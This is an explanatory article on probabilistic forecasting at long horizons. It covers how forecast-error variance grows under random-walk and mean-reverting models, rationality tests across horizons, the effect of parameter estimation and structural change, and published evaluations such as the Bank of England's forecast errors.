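# Probabilistic forecasts at long horizons: how uncertainty grows with the horizon, and how distributions are scored against point forecasts

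## What a forecast states, and how far ahead it looks

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to a quantity's possible values, whereas a point forecast gives a single number, such as 23 degrees tomorrow or 2% inflation next year. Weather services have published percentage chances of rain for decades, and forecasters in many other fields now do something similar. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the methods, mentions hospital planners, who need to know how high case numbers might go, and power-grid operators, who must balance uncertain supply and demand.

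The probabilities matter more the further ahead a forecast reaches. A company usually has a good idea of next month's sales. For the same month next year, the plausible values are much more spread out, as Hyndman and Athanasopoulos note in *The statistical forecasting perspective* (2018), a section of their forecasting textbook. A single number for each month would not show this difference.

### An example: monthly demand for one product

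Take a product that sold 100 units this month. Its demand follows a random walk, which is a series where each value is the last one plus a shock:

demand next month = demand this month + shock

The shock is the part of the new value that nobody could have predicted a month earlier. Here the shocks are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 units. The standard deviation measures spread, and in this case about two-thirds of the shocks will lie between −10 and +10. Demand has no trend or seasonal pattern. The example assumes that the forecaster knows all of this for certain, which real forecasters never do, so that the only uncertainty comes from future shocks.

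The forecast origin is the time when a forecast is made, so the forecast can use data only up to then. In the example, the origin is the end of this month, when the figure of 100 has just come in. The horizon is the time from the origin to the moment being forecast, written as *h* steps. A step here is one month, so *h* = 3 refers to demand three months from now. Weather forecasters call the horizon the lead time.

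A point forecast is a single number. For this product it is 100 next month, 100 in a year and 100 in ten years. Demand at any future date equals 100 plus the shocks between now and then, and those shocks average zero, so the forecaster has no reason to go higher or lower. In general, repeating the last value is the optimal forecast for a random walk, according to *The forecaster's toolbox*, a set of notes on Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's book.

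A point forecast can reasonably be the same for every future week, even when past sales varied widely. In *A simple example*, a chapter of their textbook on demand forecasting, Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen (2023) use 50 weeks of simulated sales to forecast 2,752 units for each of weeks 51 to 60. Many people see such a flat line as a mistake, but they argue that the past variation was noise, which a good forecast filters out. The uncertainty around the line should change with the horizon, but the line doesn't show that uncertainty.

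A predictive distribution is a forecast that expresses uncertainty by giving a probability for every range of outcomes. For example, the forecast for next month's demand could be a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. For later months in this example, the mean stays at 100 and the distribution widens.

A quantile is the value below which the forecaster expects the outcome to fall with a stated probability. If the 90% quantile of next month's demand is 112.8 units, the forecaster sees a 90% chance that demand will be below that. The 50% quantile, or median, is 100 in this example. Two quantiles make a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The 10% quantile here is 87.2, so the range from 87.2 to 112.8 is an 80% prediction interval.

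Kolassa and colleagues warn in *Choice under uncertainty*, another chapter of the same book, that people often confuse prediction intervals with confidence intervals. A confidence interval describes how well the forecaster knows an average. Suppose daily demand has a standard deviation of 20 units, and 100 days of data give an average of 500. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 496 to 504. The 95% prediction interval for tomorrow's demand runs from about 461 to 539, roughly ten times as wide. A shopkeeper who used the confidence interval to decide how much to stock would run out on many days.

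### Formulas, quantile lists and ensembles

A formula is the most compact way to state a predictive distribution. In the demand example, "normal, mean 100, standard deviation 10" is a complete description. The forecaster gets a prediction interval from it by adding and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. The multiple is 1.28 for an 80% interval and 1.96 for a 95% interval, so the 95% interval runs from 80.4 to 119.6. Probabilities are areas under the curve. Next month's demand has a 15.9% chance of exceeding 110 units and a 0.6% chance of exceeding 125. The example ignores that a normal distribution allows fractions of a unit and, far enough ahead, gives negative demand a meaningful probability.

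Many forecasters publish a list of quantiles instead. For next month's demand a short list would be:

| Probability of falling below | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand (units) | 83.6 | 87.2 | 93.3 | 100 | 106.7 | 112.8 | 116.4 |

Intervals are easy to read from this list. The outer pair of quantiles makes a 90% interval, and the 25% and 75% quantiles make a 50% interval. Probabilities are harder to read. A demand of 110 units lies between the 75% and 90% quantiles, so the chance of exceeding it is between 10% and 25%. Linear interpolation between the two quantiles gives about 17%, close to the true 15.9%. For 125 units, a reader can conclude only that the chance is below 5%, when it is in fact 0.6%. Estimating the chance of such extremes more closely requires quantiles further out or an assumption about the shape of the tails.

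An ensemble is a set of simulated futures that together represent the distribution. Weather centres make one by running their model many times from slightly different starting conditions. *Prediction intervals*, by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, describes how to make one for an ordinary data series by reusing past forecast errors. The forecaster makes a one-step forecast, adds a past error drawn at random, and treats the result as the next observation. Repeating this until the last step produces one possible future, and a computer can produce thousands.

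Getting intervals and probabilities from an ensemble is mostly counting. If an ensemble has 1,000 simulated values for next month's demand, the 80% interval is the range that remains after removing the 100 lowest and the 100 highest. The probability of demand above 110 is the share of simulated values above 110, which would be about 159 in 1,000, give or take a dozen because of random sampling. Small ensembles give coarser probabilities. An ensemble with 50 members, for example, cannot give any probability between zero and 2%.

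On real data, the choice between a normal formula and past errors sometimes changes a forecast interval. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos forecast the next day's Dow Jones share index from about 250 days of history, with a last value of 3,830. A normal formula gave an 80% interval of 3,802 to 3,858, and simulation from past errors gave nearly the same interval, 3,803 to 3,854. In the weekly sales example, the normal formula gave Kolassa and colleagues an interval of 2,154 to 3,350 for week 51, while setting aside the five largest errors on each side gave 2,302 to 3,334, which raised the lower end by about 150 units. With only 50 past errors, each end of the second interval depends on a few unusual weeks, but the first is only reliable if errors follow a bell curve.

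### Ten days, three years, a quarter of a century

Whether a horizon is long depends on the subject. The World Meteorological Organization's *Definitions of Meteorological Forecasting Ranges* put the end of medium-range weather forecasting at 240 hours, or ten days. From ten to 30 days ahead, forecasters usually stop describing particular days and give an average for a period, as a departure from the normal climate at that time of year. Long-range forecasts cover 30 days to two years. WMO (2023) kept these limits in its manual for forecasting centres.

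Central banks forecast inflation a few years ahead, because interest rates take time to affect prices. In its *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026), the Bank of England forecast that UK inflation would fall back to around its 2% target from April. According to The Star's *Bank of England risks job market to tame inflation* (2026), the Bank expected inflation to stay there for the next three years. Inflation in September was 3.5%. In November, the Bank forecast in its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) that inflation would rise to around 5% by the middle of 2027.

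Most of that revision came from a conflict in the Middle East that pushed up energy prices. The February forecast for September was about 1.5 percentage points too low, but the conflict began after it was made, so nobody could have taken it into account. The Bank's July forecast for September, made with the conflict under way and only two months to go, was 0.4 points too low. One energy shock doesn't show how good the Bank's forecasters are, but it does show why a forecast for September is hard to interpret without the date the Bank made it.

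The November report also contains two scenarios next to its central projection, one with a further sharp rise in energy prices and one with weaker consumer demand. Scenarios are useful for thinking through the consequences of a single set of assumptions, but they are not predictive distributions. Unless the forecaster attaches probabilities to them, a reader cannot use them to work out, say, the chance that inflation passes 6%.

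In world politics the horizons are longer still. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts and non-experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, whose borders would change. These forecasts looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Another question, about the use of nuclear weapons in combat, looked up to 100 years ahead, so its last part will not be resolved until 2097. The researchers would not have expected anyone to forecast who would be US president in 25 years, but 25 years was a reasonable test for the slow-changing things they chose. Over that period, change had to occur in at least 5% but fewer than 25% of cases.

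The same researchers call definitions of "long-range" "conveniently elastic". Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* counts forecasts of ten years or more as long-range, but one forecast it quotes shows that the length of a horizon can depend on the starting date used. In 1980 a forecaster put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, up 55% from 4.1 billion in 1975. The horizon is 20 years from the date of the forecast, but 25 years from the latest population figure it used.

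A workable test of how far ahead a subject can be forecast is whether today's data still improve on the historical average. Today's data stop helping much with the weather on a particular day after a couple of weeks, but they help with state borders for decades because most borders stay where they are.

### In month three, over three months, or by month three

A horizon of three months can refer to at least three different forecasts. A shop might want to know how much it will sell in the third month, how much it will sell over all three months, or whether monthly demand will drop below 80 units in any of those months. The table shows five possible futures for the example product, made up by hand to keep the table short.

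| Future | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Three-month total | Below 80 at any time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 115 | 104 | 327 | no |
| B | 94 | 88 | 97 | 279 | no |
| C | 103 | 96 | 109 | 308 | no |
| D | 91 | 79 | 86 | 256 | yes |
| E | 112 | 106 | 118 | 336 | no |

In future D, demand drops to 79 in the second month and then recovers. Across the five futures, the chance that demand is below 80 *in* month three is zero, while the chance that it falls below 80 *by* month three is one in five. A question that doesn't specify "in" or "by" is therefore ambiguous.

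Separate forecasts for each month are not enough to answer the question about the total. Besher and colleagues distinguish between a distribution for each step and a joint distribution over the whole horizon, which also describes how the steps move together. In a random walk, the steps are strongly correlated because a shock in the first month carries over into later months. Total demand over two months is 200 plus twice the first shock plus the second shock, so its standard deviation is √(20² + 10²), or about 22 units. Someone who had only the two monthly distributions and treated the months as independent would get about 17 units and underestimate the risk of a large surplus or shortage.

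Minimize Regret's blog post *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead* (2022) recommends sample paths for this problem. A sample path is one simulated future from the first step to the last, like a row of the table, and with enough paths a forecaster can answer all three of the shop's questions. Nixtla, which sells forecasting software, also recommends simulated paths to customers who want to forecast a total cost or the chance of ever crossing a threshold.

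The probability that an event happens by a given date can only stay level or rise as the horizon lengthens. Tetlock and colleagues told their forecasters that anyone who saw a 10% chance of an event within five years had to give it at least 10% within ten. Each of these forecasts is a full predictive distribution, though it is easy to mistake for a point forecast because it is a single number. A yes-or-no question has only two outcomes, so a 10% chance of "yes" implies a 90% chance of "no".

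For the product with monthly demand of 100, the forecast is centred on 100 at every horizon. The remaining questions are how wide the distribution should be after one month, one year and five years, and how to tell from the eventual sales figures whether the distribution was right.

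## How forecast errors accumulate with the horizon

In the demand example, a forecast for next month faces one shock that arrives after the forecast origin. A forecast for month four faces four:

demand in month 4 = 100 + shock 1 + shock 2 + shock 3 + shock 4

The forecast error, the outcome minus the forecast, is therefore the sum of the four shocks. Suppose the shocks are +8, −3, +5 and −12. Demand is then 108, 105, 110 and 98, and the four-month forecast misses by only 2 units, although one shock was 12 units.

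Because shocks partly cancel like this, the typical error grows more slowly than the number of shocks. The exact rate comes from the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Squaring the sum of two shocks gives their squares plus twice their product. For independent shocks with a mean of zero, the product averages zero, so the variances add up. Each shock has a variance of 10² = 100, so after *h* months the variance is 100 × *h* and the standard deviation is 10 × √*h*. If each shock has standard deviation σ, the standard deviation after *h* months is σ√*h*. *Prediction intervals* gives the same formula for a forecast that repeats the last value.

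The standard deviation of the error is therefore 10 units at one month, 20 at four months and 40 at 16, doubling each time the horizon quadruples. The 90% prediction interval runs from 84 to 116 units at one month, from 67 to 133 at four months and from 34 to 166 at 16. After five years the standard deviation is 77.5 and the interval starts at −27 units. Demand can't be negative, which is a sign that the model is unsuitable that far ahead.

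### Shocks that fade

Many quantities don't wander off like a random walk. Suppose instead that demand has a long-run average of 100, and that each month's deviation from it is 0.8 of the previous deviation plus a shock:

deviation next month = 0.8 × deviation this month + shock

If demand is 130 this month, the forecast is 124 for next month, about 112 for month four and 101 for month 16. The forecast error still consists of future shocks, but the older ones have partly faded by the time the outcome arrives. Two months ahead:

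deviation in month 2 = 0.64 × deviation this month + 0.8 × shock 1 + shock 2

The forecaster knows the first term at the origin, so the two-month error is 0.8 × shock 1 + shock 2. Its variance is 64 + 100 = 164, so its standard deviation is 12.8, compared with 14.1 for the random walk. The standard deviation rises to 15.2 at four months and 16.7 at 16 months, when only 3.5% of the first shock is left.

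The standard deviation of the forecast error eventually levels off. The variance is 100 × (1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + …), which can never exceed 100 ÷ (1 − 0.64), or about 278. The standard deviation therefore never exceeds about 16.7, which is also the standard deviation of demand around its average. Beyond a year or so, this month's figure is almost no help in forecasting demand, and the best predictive distribution is the historical one.

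Pollock, in *Forecasting with ARMA Models*, a lecture on a standard family of time-series models, derives the general formula that covers both cases:

error variance at horizon *h* = σ² × (w₀² + w₁² + … + wₕ₋₁²)

Here w₀ is 1, and each later weight is the part of a shock that remains after that many steps. In a random walk every weight is 1, so the sum grows without limit. When the weights shrink fast enough, the sum approaches the variance of the series. Hitchcock's *STAT 520* course slides show that if a shock lasts just one extra month, the error variance rises once, at step two, and then stays constant. If half of each shock carried over for one month, the standard deviation in the example would be 10 units next month and 11.2 in every month after.

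The more slowly shocks fade, the longer the standard deviation of the forecast error takes to level off. The table gives this standard deviation, in units, for the random walk and for two series that return to their average.

| Months ahead | Random walk | 0.98 of each deviation remains | 0.8 of each deviation remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 19.4 | 15.2 |
| 12 | 34.6 | 31.1 | 16.6 |
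| 16 | 40 | 34.7 | 16.7 |
| 60 | 77.5 | 48.0 | 16.7 |

The 0.98 series looks much like a random walk for the first year and very different after five.

Errors can also grow faster than the square root of the horizon. In one of Pollock's models, the monthly *change* in a series follows a random walk, so a single shock alters the trend, and its effect on the series grows each month in the ratio 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 10 units, the standard deviation of the forecast error would be 55 units at four months and 387 at 16. Few people would believe such a model of a product's sales for long.

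The same weights describe how a forecast should change when new data come in. If next month's demand is 10 units above forecast, a random walk model raises the forecast for month four by the full 10 units. For the 0.8 series, the forecast should rise by only 5.1 units, because the effect shrinks by 20% in each of the three months that follow.

### Why a longer horizon cannot help

In these examples the error grows or levels off as the horizon lengthens, but never shrinks. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, describe this as a well-known property of rational forecasts and derive several others from it. They assume squared-error loss, meaning that the forecaster wants the smallest average squared error. The optimal forecast is then the mean of the outcome given everything known at the origin, because any other forecast raises the expected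 loss by its squared distance from that mean.

Take demand in December, written *Y*, and two optimal forecasts of it: an early one, *E*, from August, and a late one, *L*, from November. In November the forecaster still has all of August's information, including the number *E*. Repeating *E* is therefore one of the options in November. *L* is the best option given November's information, so it cannot do worse than *E*:

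average of (*Y* − *L*)², given November's information ≤ average of (*Y* − *E*)², given November's information

The inequality holds whatever November's information turns out to be. It must then also hold on average over all the things that the forecaster might have learned by November, and this gives the result:

average of (*Y* − *L*)² ≤ average of (*Y* − *E*)²

The size of the gap follows from splitting the early error into two parts, *Y* − *E* = (*Y* − *L*) + (*L* − *E*). The second part is the forecast revision, which the forecaster knows in November. The first part averages zero given what the forecaster knows in November, because *L* is the mean given that information. The product of the two parts therefore also averages zero, so the early forecast's mean squared error equals the late one's plus the mean squared revision. The two mean squared errors are equal only if the forecast never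 changes between August and November. In the 0.8 series, the mean squared error is 231 at four months and 100 at one month, so the mean squared revision is 131.

A companion result concerns the forecasts themselves, which vary less as the horizon lengthens. An optimal forecast is uncorrelated with its own error, so for a series with a stable variance:

variance of the outcome = variance of the forecast + mean squared error

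In the 0.8 series, the total variance is 278 at every horizon. At one month, the forecast accounts for 178 of it and the error for 100. At four months the split is 47 and 231, and at 16 months the forecast accounts for less than 1. A long-range forecast that barely changes from one origin to the next may therefore be a good one, as long as the distribution around it is wide enough.

The main result for squared error also holds for quantile forecasts under pinball loss, which weights misses above and below a quantile differently. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023) prove this in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*. For a stable series, the expected loss of an optimal 90% quantile forecast cannot fall as the horizon lengthens.

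### Turning the result into a test

Nobody can observe whether a central bank uses all of its information, but its short-horizon forecasts cannot be optimal if their errors are larger than those of its long-horizon forecasts by more than chance would explain. The bank could have done better by keeping its old forecasts. To test for this, Patton and Timmermann average the squared errors at each horizon and compare neighbouring horizons.

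Patton and Timmermann also test whether the variance of the forecasts falls with the horizon, which needs no data on outcomes. This is useful for GDP, because statistical agencies revise their figures for years and a researcher must otherwise decide which figure counts as the outcome. But Patton and Timmermann point out that the test only checks whether the forecasts are consistent with each other, so consistent forecasts of an unrelated, invented series would pass.

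Another test uses forecast revisions. When forecasts improve, revisions move towards the outcome, and Patton and Timmermann show that the variance of the revisions cannot exceed twice their covariance with the outcome. Random noise in the forecasts makes revisions larger without moving them closer to the outcome. In simulations with 100 observations and equal noise at all horizons, this test detected the noise roughly 70–99% of the time. The best-known test, which compares squared errors across horizons, rarely did, because equal noise raises the error at every horizon and leaves the order unchanged.

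Patton and Timmermann applied the tests to the Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook forecasts for 1981 to 2000. These covered GDP growth, consumer prices and the GDP deflator (a broad price index), from the current quarter to five quarters ahead. Combined, the tests rejected optimality for all three variables. The deflator forecasts varied more at longer horizons, the opposite of what the theory requires. However, central banks often base forecasts on an assumed path for interest rates, so the published numbers may differ from the staff's best guess.

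The *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* published Patton and Timmermann's article in 2012 together with comments from other economists. In *Comment*, Croushore (2012) liked the article's tests but raised three issues, one of which is that they don't tell a forecaster what to fix. Someone whose forecasts run 0.5 points too high on average can subtract 0.5, but there is no similar correction for forecasts whose variance rises with the horizon. Another issue is that agencies sometimes change how they measure the economy. In January 1996, the US changed its method of calculating GDP and reclassified some government purchases as investment. A rational forecaster might make large revisions after such a change and fail the test.

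Croushore's third point is that conclusions about rationality often depend on the years in the sample, as Croushore had found with surveys of US inflation forecasts. Patton and Timmermann's results give this some support. When they used a fuller sample of 89 quarters instead of 79, three of the five rejections from their new tests for the deflator disappeared, although the overall evidence against optimality remained for all three variables. Rossi and Sekhposyan's *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities* later addressed conditions that change over time.

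Hoogerheide, Ravazzolo and van Dijk (2011), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk using Forecasts for Multiple Horizons*, objected to Patton and Timmermann's tests because real forecasters must estimate their models. They simulated a forecaster who had the right kind of model and estimated it from 1,000 past observations. One of the tests, a regression on past revisions, rejected this forecaster 11.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%. To correct this, they simulated many data sets from the estimated model and re-estimated it on each one to see how large the test statistic gets when the model is right. The rejection rate fell to 4.6%. Without such a correction, a rejection may only reflect estimation error, which matters most when the sample is short.

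### Cases that look like exceptions

Published forecast errors sometimes shrink as the horizon grows, but in most such cases the target date changes too. The proof compares forecasts of the same target date made from different origins, whereas a typical list of forecasts covers several target dates from a single origin.

Forecast error can be smaller at a longer horizon when sales are seasonal. Suppose a toy shop's sales are hard to predict in December, with an error of 30 units, and easier in January, with an error of 10. At the end of November, the forecast for December has three times the error of the forecast for January, even though January is further away. Still, a forecast for December made in November is at least as good as one made in October. Scheduled events can have the same effect as seasons. A hotel next to a stadium may find the night of next week's cup final harder to forecast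 than an ordinary night a month later.

Forecast errors for seasonal series can also rise in steps. Suppose each month's sales equal those of the same month last year plus an independent random shock with a standard deviation of 10 units. Forecasts one to 12 months ahead each include one shock, so their errors have a standard deviation of 10 units. Forecasts 13 to 24 months ahead include two shocks, which raises the standard deviation to 14.1 units.

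Volatility can also change permanently. Patton and Timmermann give the example of the Great Moderation, the calmer period that began in the US economy around 1984. A forecast of 1983 growth made in 1982 could well have had a larger expected error than a forecast of 1985 growth made on the same day, because 1985 fell in the calm period. When forecasts of the same year are compared, expected error again grows with the horizon.

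An average over a long period is easier to forecast than the value in its final month. If a product's monthly sales are 100 plus independent noise of 10 units, the average over the next 12 months has an error of only 2.9 units, so it is easier to forecast than next month's sales. Averaging helps less for the random walk, where the error of the 12-month average is 21 units, compared with 35 units for month 12 alone and 10 units for next month.

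The remaining exceptions suggest that the forecasts are inefficient. Patton and Timmermann construct a series in which each value is 0.1 times the previous value plus 0.8 times the one before that, plus a shock. A forecaster uses only the latest value, with a separate formula for each horizon. The mean squared error is 75% of the series' variance one step ahead but only 28% two steps ahead, because each value is much more closely related to the value two steps earlier than to the one just before it. Using both of the last two values would give an error of about 27% at either horizon, with the two-step error very slightly larger. Fosten and colleagues expect this kind of flaw where forecasters use different models for short and long horizons, or leave a relevant variable out of the short-horizon model.

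### An interval that stays the same width

Ignoring the growth of errors makes prediction intervals much too narrow at long horizons. For the random-walk product, a 90% interval one month ahead needs about 16.4 units on either side, or roughly 84 to 116. If the forecaster uses that same interval for all future months, it will contain the actual value less than 90% of the time in every month after the first, and its coverage will keep falling as the horizon grows.

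Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval, is 90% for next month. At four months, the error's standard deviation is 20, so the interval extends only 0.82 standard deviations each way, which covers 59% of outcomes under a normal distribution. At 16 months, it extends 0.41 standard deviations each way and covers 32% instead of the intended 90%.

The same mistake is milder for the series that keeps 0.8 of each deviation. Fixed-width intervals centred on the right forecast would cover 72% of outcomes at four months and about 68% from then on. A forecaster could also make the opposite mistake and apply the square-root rule to this series. The interval at month 16 would then extend 66 units either side of the forecast when 27 would be enough, and almost every outcome would fall inside it.

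One-month errors have a standard deviation of 10 units in both series, so they cannot show which of these mistakes a forecaster is making. Only errors at long horizons can, and these are slow to collect, since ten years of monthly sales contain just seven 16-month periods that don't overlap.

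## Uncertainty from estimated parameters, structural change and chaotic systems

Real forecasters, unlike the one in the demand example, have to estimate their models from past data, and their estimates are always somewhat wrong. The estimates may also stop applying when the economy changes. In some systems, such as the atmosphere, even a forecaster with perfect equations would eventually make large errors, because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. These problems are often too small to notice in forecasts one step ahead.

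### The cost of estimating a trend

Suppose the forecaster isn't sure whether demand has a trend and adds one to the model:

demand next month = demand this month + drift + shock

The forecaster estimates the drift, or average change per month, by averaging the past monthly changes. A record of *T* months contains *T* − 1 changes, so the estimate has a standard deviation of σ/√(*T* − 1). With 61 months of data and σ = 10 units, that is 10/√60, or 1.3 units, which is small compared with the monthly shocks.

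However, the forecast for month *h* adds the same estimated drift *h* times. If the estimate is 1.3 units too high, the forecast is 1.3 units too high next month and 77 units too high in five years. Future shocks partly cancel, but this error never does. The future shocks are independent of the old ones that distorted the estimate, so the two variances add up:

error variance at horizon *h* = σ² × (*h* + *h*²/(*T* − 1))

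The table compares the standard deviation of the forecast error, in units, with and without this extra term.

| Months ahead | Known drift | Drift estimated from 61 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| 60 | 77.5 | 109.5 |
| 120 | 109.5 | 189.7 |

At 60 months, estimation error raises the standard deviation from 77 units to 110. A 90% interval that ignored this error would contain about 76% of outcomes at that horizon and 66% at 120 months.

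Estimating the drift adds this uncertainty even if the true drift is zero. Assuming zero drift avoids it, but a true drift of one unit a month would then bias the five-year forecast by 60 units. With a longer record of 241 months of sales, the standard deviation at 60 months falls to 87 units, provided the drift was constant over those 20 years.

### The cost of estimating persistence

Uncertainty about how quickly shocks fade is worse. At 16 months, the standard deviation of the error was 17 units for the series that keeps 0.8 of each deviation and 40 for the random walk. Past data often can't distinguish such cases. If a forecaster has 60 months of data and estimates that 0.9 of each deviation remains after a month, the standard error of that estimate is roughly 0.06, so anything from about 0.79 to 1 is plausible. These values all give the same standard deviation one month ahead, but at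 60 months 0.79 gives 16 units, 0.9 gives 23 and 1 gives 77.

*Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) presents a method for forecasting the average of a series, such as US inflation, over the next 10 to 75 years. The method describes the persistence of the series with a number *d*. When *d* is 0, shocks have no lasting effect, and when *d* is 1, the series is a random walk. When *d* is between 0 and 1, shocks fade very slowly. When *d* is negative, slow growth tends to be followed by a rebound.

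Müller and Watson first reduce about 65 years of quarterly figures to the overall average and 12 weighted averages, whose weights follow slow waves. These capture the swings lasting a decade or more, which matter for a 30-year average. They then give every value of *d* from −0.4 to 1 the same initial probability, update the probabilities according to how well each value fits the 12 weighted averages, and combine the resulting predictive distributions. Finally, they widen the intervals where necessary so that coverage reaches the stated level whatever the true persistence. Without this widening, a nominal 90% interval could cover as few as 81% of outcomes when persistence is high.

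For US growth in GDP per person, values of *d* from −0.4 to 0.2 all fit reasonably well. For inflation, the best-fitting value was 0.65. Müller and Watson conclude that much of the uncertainty 25 years ahead comes from not knowing *d*.

The difference in persistence shows up in the intervals estimated from data to 2014. The 67% interval for average inflation widened with the horizon, from 0.4–4.5% over ten years to 0.1–5.3% over 75 years. For growth in GDP per person it narrowed, from 1.1–3.0% to 1.5–2.4%, because good and bad years cancel in a long average. But the final widening step lowered the bottom of the 75-year growth interval to 0.5%, in case the slow growth before 2014 persisted.

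The US Congressional Budget Office had published an 80% interval for 75-year growth that nearly matched Müller and Watson's interval of 1.3–2.5%. Müller and Watson attribute the match to two offsetting errors. In its simulations, the office treated the estimated parameters as exact, which made its interval too narrow, and ruled out rebounds after slow growth, which made it too wide.

Müller and Watson could not test 75-year forecasts on 65 years of data, so they used daily interest rates on US Treasury bills from 1954 to 2014. They used each 260 days of data to forecast the average over the next 130 days, which kept the horizon long relative to the data. Their widened 90% intervals contained 85% of outcomes, compared with 24% for intervals that assumed no persistence.

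### Forecasts of up to 50 years

Few researchers have checked such intervals against decades of economic outcomes. Lunsford and West (2024) did so in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper. They used 136 annual series, most of which run from the 1870s to 2020. The series cover ten variables, including GDP growth, inflation and interest rates, with data from seven to 18 countries for each variable.

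They began with the first 48 years of each series and forecast its average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. Then they moved forward a year, re-estimated the models and forecast again. They used 68% intervals because testing a 90% or 95% interval requires many rare outcomes, and the data contain few.

The comparison covers six models. One assumes that each year's value equals a constant average plus an independent shock. Another is a mean-reverting model of the same type as the 0.8 series, and a third is the random walk. The other three use the Müller–Watson method, with *d* fixed at 0, fixed at 1, or unknown. The table shows the median coverage of the 68% intervals across series for four of the models. "Reverting" series, such as GDP growth and inflation, tend to return to an average, while "persistent" series, such as interest rates and exchange rates, may not.

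| Model | Reverting, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Persistent, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant average | 50% | 42% | 27% | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Mean-reverting | 70% | 66% | 54% | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Müller–Watson, unknown *d* | 73% | 67% | 58% | 56% | 39% | 33% |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% | 70% | 72% | 78% |

The mean-reverting model and the Müller–Watson method with unknown *d* worked fairly well up to 25 years for reverting series, as did the random walk for persistent series. The constant-average model suited variables with little persistence, covering 65% of ten-year outcomes for GDP growth but only 28% for population growth.

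The random walk's near-perfect coverage of reverting series is a defect, because its intervals were far too wide. They were typically 6.6 times as wide as the constant-average model's at ten years and 24 times as wide at 50 years. The mean-reverting model's intervals were only 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide as the constant-average model's. Lunsford and West also used a score that adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. For reverting series at ten years, the constant-average and mean-reverting models scored almost the same, although the first covered 50% of outcomes and the second 70%, because the constant-average model's narrower intervals made up for its extra misses.

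The mean-reverting model did surprisingly well, matching the Müller–Watson method. Lunsford and West explain in their *Online-Only Appendix* (2024) that the model's intervals allow for an uncertain average but treat the estimated persistence as exact. They do, however, correct the estimate for ordinary regression's tendency to understate persistence in short samples. For these series, that correction seems to have mattered more than fully accounting for uncertainty about persistence.

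Lunsford and West found no well-calibrated model at 50 years, and coverage varied widely around the median. For reverting series, the Müller–Watson intervals with unknown *d* covered between 32% and 81% of outcomes in the middle half of cases. But the test is weak at that horizon, because each series contains at most two 50-year periods that don't overlap. Using many countries helps less than it seems to, since most of them went through the same world wars and post-war boom. The results also slightly overstate how well a forecaster could have done, because Lunsford and West sorted variables into the two groups with estimates from the whole period, whereas someone in 1919 would have had to guess whether interest rates return to an average.

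### When the economy changes

Estimates from past data are useful only if the future resembles the past. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026) shows what can happen when it doesn't. The table gives the root mean squared error of the Bank's forecasts in percentage points. This is the square root of the average squared error, and it equals the standard deviation of the error when forecasts are right on average.

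| Variable and period | Current quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 2015–19 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Inflation, 2022–25 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Wage growth, 2015–19 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Wage growth, 2022–25 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Unemployment, 2015–19 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Unemployment, 2022–25 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

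Inflation forecasts for the current quarter stayed accurate, because the Bank already has much of the data when it makes them. But the typical error in inflation forecasts two years ahead was eight times as large as before the pandemic. Unemployment forecasts two and three years ahead became more accurate.

UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank reran its models with actual energy prices and estimated that energy explains about half of the miss. Other global factors, such as supply bottlenecks, explain most of the rest. A forecaster in mid-2021 could hardly have predicted these shocks. But the Bank's medium-term forecasts of inflation and wages remained too low after the peak, which the shocks explain less well. The Bank suggests that high inflation fed into wages, and that there may have been a longer-lasting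 change in how firms and workers set prices and wages. If so, parameters estimated from earlier decades would understate how long inflation lasts after a shock.

The Bank's forecasts were about as accurate as those of simple models at long horizons. Over 2015–25, a model that uses only inflation's own recent values had errors 3.2 times as large as the Bank's for the current quarter, 1.2 times as large one year ahead, and about the same size at two and three years. The Bank's main economic model, run without staff judgement, did slightly better than the published forecasts at two and three years, with errors 0.9 times as large.

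The Bank attributes much of the deterioration in its forecasts to a more volatile economy, because the simple models' forecasts also got worse after the pandemic. That is a fair inference, but the comparison can't reveal a flaw that all the forecasts share. The simple models were fitted to data that began in 1997, when UK inflation was low and stable, so they had no precedent for 2022 either.

Intervals built from past errors contain far too few outcomes in such a period. A 90% interval for inflation two years ahead, based on the 2015–19 errors and their standard deviation of 0.6 points, would extend about one point either side of the forecast. If the errors that followed were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, the interval would contain about 16% of outcomes.

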